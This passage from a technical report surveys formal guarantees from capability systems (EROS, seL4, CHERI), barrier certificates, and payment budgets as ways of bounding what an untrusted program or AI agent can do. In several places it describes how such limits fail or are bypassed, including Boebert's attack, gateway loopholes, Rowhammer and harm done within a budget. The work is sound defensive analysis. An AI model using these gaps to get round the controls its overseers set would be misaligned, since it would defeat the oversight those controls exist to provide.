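| Permission to send messages to the developer's update service | unconfined |

The last entry alone makes the constructor report that the phone book could reach the outside, even if the phone book would only ever request updates, because the test ignores what the program's code does. The second entry illustrates the third rule, which lets a developer build a large program out of many confined parts. The constructor tests each capability once, when the developer installs it, so it can answer a user's question by looking up a single stored bit.

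A developer might supply a fake constructor that always answers "no". To guard against this, the user asks the metaconstructor, which can recognise its own products, whether it made this constructor. The user got access to the metaconstructor from the software that set up the account, and Shapiro says the chain of trust ends there. He admits that an attacker could break this chain by getting the user's programs to accept a fake metaconstructor together with a fake constructor. Where users are naive, he suggests letting only the system's installer create constructors.

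In *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000), Shapiro and Samuel Weber gave a mathematical model of a broad class of capability systems that includes EROS. The model describes which processes and objects hold which capabilities, and how each operation changes this. They stated confinement as a condition on the model and proved that a new program meets it after any sequence of operations, provided that a few checks succeed at the start. The constructor's tests are meant to establish that starting condition. The theorem is about the model, so it does not show that the EROS kernel's code behaves as the model describes.

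The result also covers only open communication, so a confined program may still leak data through covert channels. Shapiro notes that it could not leak a capability that way. The program never holds a capability that would let it transfer one, and a receiver cannot create one from nothing.

### Boebert's attack and the data diode

A 1984 paper by Earl Boebert seemed to show that capabilities could not even enforce a standard military rule. Under this rule, information may flow from programs with a lower clearance to programs with a higher one, and never back. (Security researchers call the formal version the *-property, pronounced "star property".) Miller and Shapiro name the two programs Q, who has secret clearance, and Bond, who has top secret clearance. Suppose they share a region of memory. Q may read and write it, and Bond may only read it. The attack takes four steps:

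1. Q stores a copy of its own write capability in the shared memory.
2. Bond reads the memory and now holds the write capability.
3. Bond uses it to write top secret data into the memory.
4. Q reads the data.

Every step is a legal use of a capability. Boebert concluded that an "unmodified" capability machine can't enforce the rule, and others repeated this for decades. According to Miller and Shapiro, Richard Kain and Carl Landwehr made essentially the same claim in a 1987 paper and supported it only by citing and summarising Boebert.

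Their reply is a small program written by Cassie, a customer who wants to run Q and Bond under this rule. She puts it where the shared memory was:

```
stored := 0
writer = object that, on "write n":
    if n is not an integer: fail
    stored := n
reader = object that, on "read":
    return stored
```

Cassie gives the writer to Q and the reader to Bond. Miller and Shapiro call this arrangement a data diode, after the electronic part that passes current in one direction. Q's attempt at step 1 fails because the writer accepts only integers, not capabilities. Bond can receive numbers but not send them, and Q can't read back the numbers it writes. A calculation from the graph alone would still find a path from Q to Bond and have to assume that capabilities could travel along it, so here too, finding the tighter limit on authority depends on knowing what the code does.

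This works only if Q and Bond have no other connection. Cassie ensures that by creating both from a "factory", a simplified constructor that contains only a program's text, and adding the capabilities she chooses. She couldn't do the same with a Bond who was already running and had other connections. Miller and Shapiro accept that Cassie can set terms for programs that enter an environment she controls, but can't remove rights that other programs already have.

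The reply also requires data and capabilities to be strictly separate. In some systems, a capability is just a long number that is hard to guess. Q could send that number through the diode, the integer check would accept it, and Bond would have the write capability again. For this reason, Shapiro says that only systems that prevent capabilities from being handled as data can confine them. Signed tokens of the kind web services use lack this protection.

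Some processors distinguish data from capabilities in hardware. Skorstengaard, Devriese and Birkedal, in *Reasoning About a Machine with Local Capabilities*, describe machines that do this with a tag on every word of memory. The tag stops Bond from turning a number into a capability. Tags alone would not stop Boebert's attack, because Q would be storing a real capability, whose tag would still be valid when Bond read it. The system would also have to prevent capabilities from being stored in the shared memory, or put a program like the diode between Q and Bond. seL4 distinguishes data from capabilities in the kernel, with separate Write and Grant rights.

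Boebert's argument is therefore sound for a machine where programs share memory that can hold capabilities and nothing checks what they store there, but not for capability systems in general. Miller and Shapiro's diode needs no new hardware, but it needs a few lines of trusted code and an analysis that accounts for them.

### Proving things about unknown callers

Anyone can check the diode by reading it. Larger programs need a more systematic method, and the first requirement is a precise statement of what to prove. Miller's thesis had defined permission and authority informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, proposed formal definitions for a small object-oriented language. They distinguish what an object can do now (current) from what it may be able to do later (eventual), and limits that use only the graph (topological) from limits that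 also use the code (behavioural). In the case where Alice gave Bob a caretaker for Carol, these distinctions give four different answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does Bob have permission to use Carol now? | No, he holds only the forwarder |
| Could he gain it later, judging by the graph? | Maybe, because the forwarder holds Carol |
| Could he gain it later, given the forwarder's code? | No, if Carol never hands out a reference to herself |
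| Could he affect Carol, given the forwarder's code? | Yes, until Alice revokes |

The topological and behavioural answers both hold whatever Bob's code is, though the behavioural one also depends on the forwarder and Carol behaving as described. The definitions make such claims exact, but proving that a particular module satisfies one requires a program logic, a set of rules for deriving facts about code.

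Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) give a simple case in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*. A program has a memory cell that must always contain an even number, and it has to share the cell with untrusted code. It hands over a wrapper that can only read the cell. The paper's logic can prove that a program which exports only suitably wrapped values is "robustly safe", meaning that no outside code, however hostile, can break the program's internal invariants. A paper by Frank Piessens and co-authors develops a related method for a core version of JavaScript. The method handles restricted access to shared data structures and components that may communicate only over certain channels.

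An invariant like "the number is always even" forbids an effect altogether. Often the effect should be possible, but only for the right party. Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about External Calls*, use the example of a shop with an account. Anyone who has a reference to the account can pay money in, but withdrawing money also requires the account's key. To sell an item, the shop runs roughly this code:

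```
old = account.balance
buyer.pay(account, price)
if account.balance == old + price: send the item
otherwise: tell the buyer that payment has not arrived
```

The shop's programmer has to pass the account to `buyer.pay` without having seen its code. That code may call back into the shop, or call other programs that do. The programmer needs to know that the call will not empty the account.

The logic handles this with two ideas. The key is "protected" if no outside object that the running method can reach, directly or through other objects, has a reference to it, and the shop is not passing it to outside code as an argument. A "scoped invariant" is a condition that, once true while outside code is running, stays true whenever outside code runs until the current call returns, including during every nested call.

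It matters that the rule applies only during the current call, because the account's owner may be outside the shop with the key, waiting for the sale to finish. If no outsider could ever hold the key, the money would be impossible to withdraw. The scoped rule requires only that the buyer cannot reach the owner during the sale, so the owner can still withdraw the money afterwards.

Drossopoulou and colleagues use these ideas to state two scoped invariants for the shop's module: a protected key stays protected, and the balance does not fall while the key is protected. Together they guarantee that, whatever the buyer's code, if the buyer had no way to reach the key before a sale, the balance afterwards is at least what it was. This doesn't ensure that the buyer will pay, so the shop checks the balance. It also doesn't ensure that every buyer starts without access to the key, since any program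 with a reference to the shop can call its public methods.

They compare three versions of the module. All three have the same method for transferring money, which checks the key before it does anything. They differ in the method for setting the key:

- The first version sets a key only if the account has none.
- The second replaces the key only for a caller who presents the old one.
- The third lets any caller set a new key at any time.

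In the third version, an attacker who has a reference to the account makes a key, sets it and transfers 1,000 to another account. The transfer method is correct when read by itself, and the attacker uses it as written. The first two versions satisfy both invariants and the third satisfies neither. The invariants reveal the mistake because they cover everything outside code can do with the module, in any order.

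Drossopoulou and colleagues proved that their logic is sound, meaning that every guarantee proved in it is true, and checked the proof for the shop in the proof checker Coq. The logic covers programs that run one step at a time. It assumes that outside code can reach the shop only through its public methods, and can't forge references or read private fields. The language runtime, kernel or processor underneath the shop has to enforce these limits.

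## What has been proved about real kernels and processors?

The developers of seL4 proved that the kernel's own code keeps programs within their rights, whereas most developers rely on testing to show this. Elkaduwe and colleagues had already modelled the kernel's rules.

A proof finished in July 2009 showed that the seL4 kernel's C code does only what a mathematical specification allows, so any limit on the specification's behaviour also applies to the code. In 2011, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues used this in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* to prove limits on what a program can change and which rights it can gain.

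### Labels and the policy

A running seL4 system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, too many to review one by one. The designer therefore sorts everything the kernel manages, including threads (running programs or parts of them), memory and stores of capabilities, into a few groups, each with a label. One label might cover a whole component, such as a network driver with its threads and private memory. An endpoint, the kernel object through which threads exchange messages, usually gets its own label when two components share it, to show the direction of each message.

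The policy is a graph whose nodes are labels. Each arrow carries one of seven kinds of right:

| Kind | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Send | sending messages through an endpoint |
| Receive | receiving messages from an endpoint |
| Reset | evicting threads that are waiting at an endpoint |
| Grant | sending capabilities along with messages |
| Read | reading memory |
| Write | writing memory |
| Everything | complete control of the target |

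The kernel has many more than seven kinds of rights. Sewell and colleagues classify any right outside the first six as Everything, which overstates some rights but never understates one. They call the seven kinds "authority", but they are permissions as this report has used the terms so far.

### Four conditions on the policy

Some policies cannot hold. If a program may hand capabilities to a neighbour, no policy that denies the neighbour those capabilities will survive for long. Sewell and colleagues therefore require the policy to be "well-formed" for the component whose thread is calling the kernel, which they call the subject. There are four conditions:

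1. **No control over others.** The subject holds Everything over its own label only.
2. **Full control of itself.** The subject holds every kind of right over its own label.
3. **Grant means mutual control.** If one label holds Grant over an endpoint and another holds Receive over it, each holds Everything over the other.
4. **Interrupts.** If a hardware interrupt can send a message to some object, the subject may send to that object too.

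The Grant condition is strict because, in seL4, a sender that puts a capability into the receiver's store can later take it back, which gives the sender some power over what the receiver holds. Under this condition and the one against controlling others, a subject can exchange capabilities only within its own label. The labels correspond to the groups in the office example.

The interrupt condition is needed because the proof attributes every change during a kernel call to the component that was running. An interrupt can arrive at any moment, and the kernel may deliver its message during a call by an unrelated component. The policy therefore has to let that component send the message.

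### When a kernel state refines a policy

Sewell and colleagues next compare the rights present in the kernel at one moment with the policy. Most rights are capabilities, but some take other forms. A page table, which maps a program's addresses to physical memory, gives access without a further capability check. A thread that has begun to send a message can finish, because the kernel saves time by not checking the capability again. A program that holds a capability also has some power over the places where capabilities derived from it are stored.

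Let *G*(*s*) be the set of all such rights in state *s*, with each thread and object replaced by its label. Apart from a consistency check on interrupts, the state *refines* the policy *P* for a subject *u* when two things are true:

- *G*(*s*) ⊆ *P*
- *P* is well-formed for *u*

The first line is the invariant of the toy system. If a thread in a component called Driver holds a capability to write to memory labelled Screen, the state refines the policy only if *P* contains an arrow (Driver, Write, Screen).

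### The two theorems

Suppose a thread belonging to *u* calls the kernel in state *s*, and the call ends in state *s*′. The theorems are:

- **Integrity:** if *s* refines *P* for *u*, then *P* allows *u* to make every change between *s* and *s*′. In symbols, refines(*P*, *u*, *s*) ⟹ integrity(*P*, *u*, *s*, *s*′).
- **Authority confinement:** if *s* refines *P* for *u*, then so does *s*′. In symbols, refines(*P*, *u*, *s*) ⟹ refines(*P*, *u*, *s*′).

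Both also need general facts about the kernel's internal state, which the earlier correctness proof showed to hold whenever a program enters the kernel.

A list of rules defines the changes that *P* allows. The subject may change anything under its own label, and anything may stay unchanged. If the subject holds Send over an endpoint, the kernel may write a message into the registers of a thread waiting there and set that thread running, but it may change those registers only if the message transfer completes. Other rules cover receiving, resetting an endpoint and writing to memory.

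Integrity therefore goes further than the toy invariant, which limited a program's rights but not how the program used them. Integrity limits the changes a component can make directly to anything the kernel manages. It does not limit what other components do after reading the component's messages, because those changes count as theirs.

### From one call to a whole run

Authority confinement extends to any number of calls by the same induction as in the toy system.

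Integrity compares two states, so it needs another step. A rule can hold for each call and fail for two together. "At most one file changes" is an example, since two calls can change two files. Sewell and colleagues proved that integrity does not have this problem:

integrity(*P*, *u*, *s*₀, *s*₁) and integrity(*P*, *u*, *s*₁, *s*₂) ⟹ integrity(*P*, *u*, *s*₀, *s*₂)

When *u* makes a series of calls that takes the system through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, confinement keeps every state within the policy, so the integrity theorem applies to each call. Allowed changes are transitive, so together the calls make one allowed change from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ. Between calls, a program's own instructions can write only to memory that its page tables expose, which the policy already counts as Write.

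Threads from different components take turns running, and a policy that is well-formed for one component may not be for another. Sewell and colleagues therefore proved a version of the theorems for a set of subjects. If the policy is well-formed for all of them, the result holds for their calls in any order.

*Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022), a talk by an engineer at the seL4 company Kry10, describes the practical consequence for static systems. No component in such a system controls another, so the policy is well-formed for every component at once. If the starting state refines the policy, every later state does too. Brecknell's version has eleven kinds of right. It splits sending into messages and notifications, adds kinds for procedure calls between programs, and renames "Everything" to "Control".

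### The router that the theorem covers and the manager it does not

The example in the 2011 paper is a device that lets one terminal use two networks, A and B, with different levels of secrecy. The terminal may be connected to A or to B, and no information may pass between them. The device has four components:

- a timer
- a controller, which takes the user's request to switch networks
- a router, which carries traffic between the terminal and one of the networks
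- a router manager, which destroys the old router after a switch request, creates a new one and connects it to the other network

The router is an entire copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code that nobody is going to verify. The theorems do not require that code to be verified. The policy is well-formed for the router, the timer and the controller, so all three stay within it whatever their code does, even if an attacker takes over the router completely.

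The policy is not well-formed for the router manager. The manager can destroy and rebuild the router and has access to every network, so it breaks the condition against controlling others. The kernel would let the manager connect one router to A and B at once, because the manager has the rights to do so. Sewell and colleagues leave the manager out of the theorem and rely on a separate argument about its code, which is feasible because the manager is small.

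A run that switches from B to A then divides like this:

| Component running | Basis for the limit on what changes |
|---|---|
| Timer | the two theorems |
| Controller | the two theorems |
| Router manager | a proof about the manager's own code |
| New router | the two theorems, with a new policy |

The new policy is necessary because the old one did not let a router reach A. The theorems assume that the policy stays fixed during each kernel call, and the proof about the manager must show that the next policy is acceptable. Brecknell's general rule is that anyone who builds a system that changes while it runs must prove that each trusted component sets up a well-formed policy for the components it controls.

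So the bound holds no matter how many actions untrusted components take, but one action by a trusted component can replace it. So can one action by any program that creates components or hands out their rights.

### What the proof cost

The two security proofs took about 10 person-months over four months and came to 10,500 lines, including the router example. They took relatively little work because they built on the correctness proof. That proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an article by one of the kernel's creators.

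Sewell and colleagues had first tried, in two ways, to show that the kernel follows the take-grant rules directly. Both attempts got stuck because one kernel call does the work of several take-grant steps, and a capability may move or disappear partway through, so the conditions for the next step no longer hold. They avoided the problem by comparing each state with a policy that does not change during the call.

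The integrity proof revealed no integrity violations in the kernel and led to no changes in its code. An earlier proof had exposed a few faults in the specification, which the developers had removed. For example, read-only capabilities to threads had given more access than their name suggested.

### Memory as a capability

A program can harm others without touching their data by using up the machine's memory. Many kernels keep a common pool of memory for their own records, and a program that creates thousands of threads can exhaust it. seL4 has no such pool. According to Heiser, the kernel keeps its fixed data and a small stack of bounded size, and gives all free memory to the first program as "untyped" capabilities. A program uses the "retype" operation to turn untyped memory into a thread, a page table, an endpoint or an ordinary page.

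A program that creates a thread must therefore supply the memory for the kernel's records about that thread from its own allowance. Suppose a component has 1 MiB of untyped memory and every object it creates takes 4 KiB. It can have 256 objects at once, and any attempt to create another fails. It can delete objects and create new ones for as long as it runs, but it never occupies more than 1 MiB. RISC-V International points out that the integrity proof also covers the availability of memory, since no component can take another's memory.

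A manager that divides memory among others can keep the original capability and use it to take all the memory back. In Brecknell's terms, this gives the manager Control over every object made from that memory, so it is trusted in the same way as the router manager.

*The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020, revised January 2025) states that the kernel's integrity and availability proofs do not cover timeliness. A newer version of the kernel, MCS, gives each thread a budget of processor time. For example, a budget of 2 microseconds in every 10 limits a thread to 20 per cent of a processor. The kernel's developers finished the correctness proof for MCS on one processor family in 2026, but the security theorems do not yet cover MCS.

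### Which versions of the kernel the proofs cover

A proof applies to a particular kernel configuration on a particular processor. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, together with announcements from 2026, gives this picture:

| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and authority confinement |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | proved | proved |
| 32-bit Arm, IMX8MM board | proved | not listed |
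| 32-bit Arm, able to host guest operating systems | proved | not listed |
| 64-bit Arm, able to host guest operating systems | proved | proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets (MCS) | proved | not listed |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | proved | not listed |

The three configurations with integrity proofs also have confidentiality proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported the last of these confidentiality proofs in 2026. On the Sabre Lite board, an automatic tool also checks that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so the result does not depend on the compiler.

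All of these proofs are for a single processor core. No integrity theorem covers seL4 on several cores or on an Intel chip, even though the kernel has the same name as the verified versions and shares much of their code.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the assumptions under the theorems. Different people have to make sure that each one holds:

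| Assumption | Who has to establish it |
|---|---|
| The processor behaves as its formal description specifies, and nobody has tampered with it | the chip's maker, and whoever runs the machine |
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct (the figure for Arm) | the kernel's developers, by review and testing |
| Code that manages caches and address translation is correct | the kernel's developers, by review and testing |
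| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct first state | the kernel's developers |
| Devices that write to memory directly do not overwrite the kernel | the system's builder, by verifying their drivers |
| The starting capabilities match a well-formed policy | the system's builder |

The assumption about devices is the one most likely to matter to someone building an ordinary computer. Many network cards and disks write to memory without going through the processor, so page tables do not restrict them. Some machines have a separate unit, the IOMMU, that can restrict them, but no verified configuration accounts for it yet.

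Developers can describe the intended starting layout of capabilities in a language called capDL, and a loader creates that layout when the machine starts. A proof covers this loader on the Sabre Lite board. In January 2025, Heiser said the proofs for capDL and for Microkit, the recommended toolkit for building such systems, were incomplete and based on an older version of Microkit.

The table omits timing because timing limits what the theorems cover. Integrity concerns what a component can change, and a program changes nothing by measuring how long things take.

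These assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) reports two flaws that affected verified configurations. In one, a program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. The flaw affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm without support for guest systems, a configuration that includes the Sabre Lite board, which has a complete set of proofs. Triggering it required certain rights over memory mappings. Systems built with the usual toolkits do not give their components those rights, but any component with untyped memory could have created a thread that had them.

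In the other, the kernel did not properly save and restore one processor register when switching between guest operating systems. With precise timing, one guest could overwrite a value that belonged to another, an integrity violation that no policy allowed. The theorems are still correct, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance and context switching work correctly.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no correctness defects in verified code since 2009 and no integrity defects since the integrity proof, but some defects in every class of code that the proofs assume to be correct. The developers later audited that assumed code for release 17.0.0 and fixed more security problems, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported. Anyone relying on the proofs should therefore still install updates and look most closely at whatever the proofs assume.

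### Capabilities in the processor

A kernel like seL4 separates programs from one another, but within one program any instruction can use any of the program's memory. CHERI, a processor design developed since 2010 by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, applies capabilities within a program. In place of an ordinary pointer, which is only a memory address, a CHERI program can use a capability that also carries lower and upper bounds, a list of permissions and a hidden tag. The processor checks all of these each time the program uses the capability.

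The tag is the kind of marker that Skorstengaard and colleagues describe. If a program writes ordinary data over a capability in memory, the processor clears the tag, and the value can no longer serve as a capability.

Suppose a program has a capability to read and write addresses 1000 to 1999. It can make a narrower one that only reads addresses 1200 to 1299 and pass it to a library. This is attenuation in hardware. The program cannot make a capability for addresses 900 to 1999, because instructions can narrow a capability but not widen it. This property is called monotonicity.

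Monotonicity for single instructions is not quite enough, because a program can also load capabilities from memory. Suppose that address 1504 holds a capability to write to addresses 8000 to 8099. The program starts with one capability in its registers and has two after loading this one. The second capability is new to the registers, but the program could have loaded it from the start.

The bound should therefore apply to the set of capabilities the program can *reach*. This set starts with the capabilities in the registers. It then includes every capability the program could load through one already in the set, every narrower version of those, and every sealed capability the program can unseal. The process repeats until nothing new appears. In the example, the capability to addresses 8000 to 8099 is in the set both before and after the load.

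Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues (2020), in *Rigorous Engineering for Hardware Security*, proved that ordinary execution cannot enlarge this set. They used Isabelle, the proof checker used for seL4, on a model of a complete CHERI instruction set. The model is detailed enough to boot an operating system. The proof is again by induction, over single instructions.

The guarantee lasts until control passes to another domain, meaning code with different rights. This happens when the program calls a sealed pair of capabilities, one for code and one for data, which the processor unseals as it jumps to the new code. It also happens when an error or interrupt transfers control to the operating system, which has its own capabilities. In both cases the code that now runs can reach things the program could not. What the program gets back depends on that code, much as the terminal's separation from the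 wrong network depends on the router manager.

Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello. Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*, proved the same property, monotonicity, for Morello, starting from Arm's official specification. The specification's 62,000 lines became 210,000 lines in Isabelle. To manage this size, they identified a small set of properties that any CHERI instruction set should have, proved once that these properties imply monotonicity, and checked that Morello's instructions have them.

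These proofs have assumptions of the same kinds as seL4's:

- **Hardware:** the chip's maker has to ensure that the circuits carry out the instruction set as specified.
- **Boot:** the processor starts with capabilities to all of memory. The boot code and operating system have to narrow them before any untrusted program runs, since a program that starts with everything cannot gain anything and monotonicity then protects nobody.
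- **Configuration:** the operating system controls which physical memory lies behind each address, so it must not move another program's data behind an address that the program can already reach. The system's builder also has to check the code behind each sealed pair.
- **Timing:** an instruction-set model describes results and not how long they take, so the proofs do not cover what a program learns from delays.

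### From the instruction set to the circuit

An instruction set describes what a processor should do, but a chip can fail to match it. In *VeriCHERI*, Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2024) address the hardware assumption by checking the register-transfer design, the detailed description of registers and logic from which engineers produce the chip. They require that code not read or alter memory outside its capabilities, rather than comparing the design with an instruction-set model, and break this requirement down into as few as four properties for a tool to check. The properties are unbounded, so a proof covers any number of clock cycles, and a failed check points to a vulnerability. They applied the method to a small RISC-V processor with a variant of CHERI.

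Even this proof assumes a design in which every stored bit keeps its value until the logic changes it, whereas real memory cells can lose or change their contents. Heiser says that seL4's guarantees are void under radiation, overclocking or Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory. The same reasoning applies to CHERI. If a disturbance changed a capability's upper bound from 1999 to 9999, the processor would accept the wider range as genuine. The proof that no instruction widens a capability would still be correct, because it covers only changes made by instructions.

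## Why can an authority bound survive any number of actions when a bound on physical state may not?

The seL4 and CHERI theorems show that certain things never happen, however many steps a program takes. Control engineers prove similar statements about physical machines, for example that a drone never leaves a safe region or that a tank never overheats. Both kinds of proof can cover an unlimited number of steps by induction, but they require different assumptions about the world.

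### A tank that never overheats

One tool for bounding physical state is the barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state a machine can be in. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) gives three conditions for machines that change continuously. The number must be zero or less in every starting state, above zero in every unsafe state, and falling wherever it equals zero. A machine that meets these conditions stays safe for an unbounded time, because the number would have to rise above zero before the machine became unsafe, and the last condition prevents that.

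For systems that move in separate steps, *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) uses a different last condition, which requires that the number never increase from one step to the next.

Consider a tank of oil that starts at 20°C, in a room that is also at 20°C. The oil must stay below 90°C. In each minute:

- the oil loses 10 per cent of the difference between its temperature and the room's
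- the heater adds between 0 and 5 degrees, as its controller chooses
- outside influences, such as sunshine on the tank, add or remove up to 1 degree

If *T* is the temperature now, *u* the heater's contribution and *d* the disturbance, the temperature a minute later is

*T*′ = 20 + 0.9(*T* − 20) + *u* + *d*, with 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 5 and −1 ≤ *d* ≤ 1.

Let the certificate *B*(*T*) be the number of degrees by which the oil exceeds 80°C, or zero otherwise. *B* is zero at the start and at least 10 in every unsafe state, so to prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state, it remains to show that *B* never increases.

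Oil that starts at 80°C loses 6 degrees in a minute and gains at most 6, so it ends the minute at 80°C or below. If it starts at a lower temperature, it ends at a lower one, given the same *u* and *d*. If it starts above 80°C, it loses more than 6 degrees and gains at most 6, so it cools. *B* therefore never increases, and the oil never reaches 90°C.

The proof holds however the controller chooses *u* within its range, so it covers faulty and hostile controllers, much as the seL4 theorems cover any program in an untrusted component. A physical bound can therefore also hold for every program and any number of actions, as long as the formula is right.

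### When the disturbance exceeds its assumed bound

*Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) includes the set of possible disturbances in the problem definition. A certificate covers only the disturbances in that set. For the tank, the set runs from −1 to 1 degree per minute.

Suppose that a steam pipe beside the tank starts to leak and adds 2.5 degrees a minute while the heater is on full. At 80°C the oil now gains 7.5 degrees and loses 6:

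| Minutes after the leak starts | Temperature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0°C |
| 1 | 81.5°C |
| 5 | 86.1°C |
| 10 | 89.8°C |
| 11 | 90.3°C |

The proof can fail even when the oil cannot overheat. A disturbance above 1 degree a minute invalidates the step at 80°C, but the oil stays below 90°C unless the disturbance exceeds 2 degrees a minute. Between 1 and 2, an engineer could find a different certificate. Above 2, no certificate exists, because the oil can overheat.

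Other parts of the formula can be wrong too. If somebody wraps the tank in an insulating jacket, so that it loses 6 per cent of the temperature difference each minute, the oil can climb towards 120°C with the heater on full, even though every disturbance stays within the assumed limit.

In *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied machines that follow differential equations with disturbances over a fixed period. They proved that a time-dependent certificate exists if and only if the machine is safe under every disturbance in the model. For such machines, safety in the model always has a proof of this form, although it may be hard to find. Better mathematics would not show whether the model describes the actual machine, which has to be checked by measurement.

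### Where the step rules come from

The tank's formula describes oil, heat and a room, so events in the room can make it false. In the toy system of three rights, the corresponding rule was that a new right enters the set *G* only if the policy *P* contains it. The base system's code implements that rule, so a heat wave that changes the tank's next temperature does not change how the kernel handles a request for "send mail".

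The program chooses which requests to make, and the base system computes the result of each one. The proof covers every kind of request, so it holds for any program that makes requests and any messages that influence that program. We therefore don't need to predict how the agent or its surroundings will behave.

| | Oil tank | Rights held by a program |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof limits | the temperature | the set of rights |
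| Starting condition | oil at 20°C | an initial grant within the policy |
| Rule for each step | a formula for heating and cooling | the base system's code for each request |
| What the proof covers | every heater setting, and disturbances up to 1 degree | every program and every input |
| What would make the conclusion false | a larger disturbance or a different rate of heat loss | a fault in enforcement, an action that avoids the check, or a wrong initial grant |

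Both columns have the same logical form. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) describes the certificate for a machine that switches between modes as an inductive invariant, which the toy proof also used.

Three conditions on the base system take the place of the world model:

- **Correct enforcement.** The base system must follow its own rules. It must also be isolated, so that the program cannot write to the variables in which the base system keeps its records.
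- **Complete mediation.** No action may bypass the check, although a system may offer many ways to do one thing, such as sending a message.
- **A correct initial grant.** The starting rights must lie within the policy, and the policy must be the one its author intended.

These claims are also about the physical world, since a kernel runs on a chip. But they concern one machine that people designed to follow fixed rules and can inspect before use. They do not cover the weather, suppliers' behaviour or the agent's aims.

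The two kinds of assumption also hold up differently over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on formal guarantees for AI systems, includes a calculation for a proof that covers *n* steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any minute, this lower bound falls to 59 per cent after a year and about half of one per cent after ten years. The tank may still be safe then, but the proof gives little reason to think so.

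The risk of a random memory fault in a chip grows with the number of actions, as the risk of breaking a physical bound can, so no authority bound on real hardware avoids this growing risk. A mistake in a kernel's code, by contrast, is there from the first action or not at all, and further actions matter only because they give an attacker more chances to find it.

### A budget that only falls

Even with perfect enforcement, a limit may grow with the number of actions if it limits the wrong quantity. Suppose an agent pays invoices through a gateway that holds the bank credentials, so that the gateway is the base system and every payment passes through it. The owner considers three limits:

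- a cap of $50 on each payment
- a quota of $200 a day
- a lifetime budget of $1,000, which payments reduce and nothing increases

With only a $50 cap on each payment, *n* payments can total 50*n* dollars. With a $200 daily quota, the total after *d* days can reach 200*d* dollars. A lifetime budget of $1,000 limits the total to that amount for any number of payments or days.

Let *b* be the money left in the agent's budget and *s* the money spent, so that *b* = 1,000 and *s* = 0 at the start. When the agent asks to pay *a* dollars, the gateway checks that 0 < *a* ≤ *b*. If so, it makes the payment, subtracts *a* from *b* and adds *a* to *s*; otherwise it refuses. Each step keeps *b* + *s* = 1,000 and *b* ≥ 0, so *s* can never exceed 1,000.

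Here is the most that an agent could spend if it tried to make twenty payments of $50 every day:

| Days | Payments attempted | Cap only | Cap and daily quota | Cap and lifetime budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 100 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 30 | 600 | $30,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| 365 | 7,300 | $365,000 | $73,000 | $1,000 |

The cap is a sound invariant for each payment and the quota for each day, but neither limits total spending. The lifetime budget does, though on its own it would let the agent spend everything at once on the first day, so the owner has a reason to apply all three limits together.

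Small changes to the gateway would break the proof:

- **Negative amounts.** If the gateway checked only that *a* ≤ *b*, a "payment" of −$500 would raise the budget by $500.
- **Simultaneous requests.** If two requests for $50 arrive when $50 is left, and the gateway checks both before subtracting either, both go through. The check and the subtraction must form a single step.
- **Refunds.** If refunds go back into the budget, the agent can pay out far more than $1,000 in total, although its net spending stays within the limit.
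- **Subscriptions.** If a supplier can charge the account directly every month, those charges never reach the gateway, and mediation is no longer complete.

### Harm within the limit

With a $1,000 budget, the owner cannot lose more than that from the account through the agent's payments, because the gateway itself controls the total paid. But the budget does not limit what the money buys, so $50 could pay for printer paper or for a stranger to break a window.

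The agent could also pay for an insulating jacket for the oil tank and its installation. The gateway would record a permitted payment, and the budget invariant would hold. But the tank would then lose heat more slowly than its formula assumes, so the proof that it never overheats would no longer apply. To turn a limit in dollars into a limit on harm, the owner would need to know the most harm that spending a dollar can cause, which requires a model of the world.

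Two harmless rights can also do harm together, like the mail assistant's rights to read its owner's mailbox and to send mail.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a monitor for a similar pair of rights, reading files and sending messages. The monitor records what the program has done using two states, "no file read" and "file read". The program may do anything in the first state, but reading a file moves the monitor to the second. The program may then do anything except send a message, and the monitor stops it if it tries.

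Under this rule, an assistant could send messages before reading files but not afterwards. The rule is stricter than its purpose requires, since it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the files. It works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending, and Schneider warns that some of these may be deep inside the system.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked what any monitor of this sort could achieve. He considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps as it runs and stop the program when it is about to break the policy. Kernels and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor does not analyse the program's code, so it does not know what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. An enforceable policy must therefore meet three conditions:

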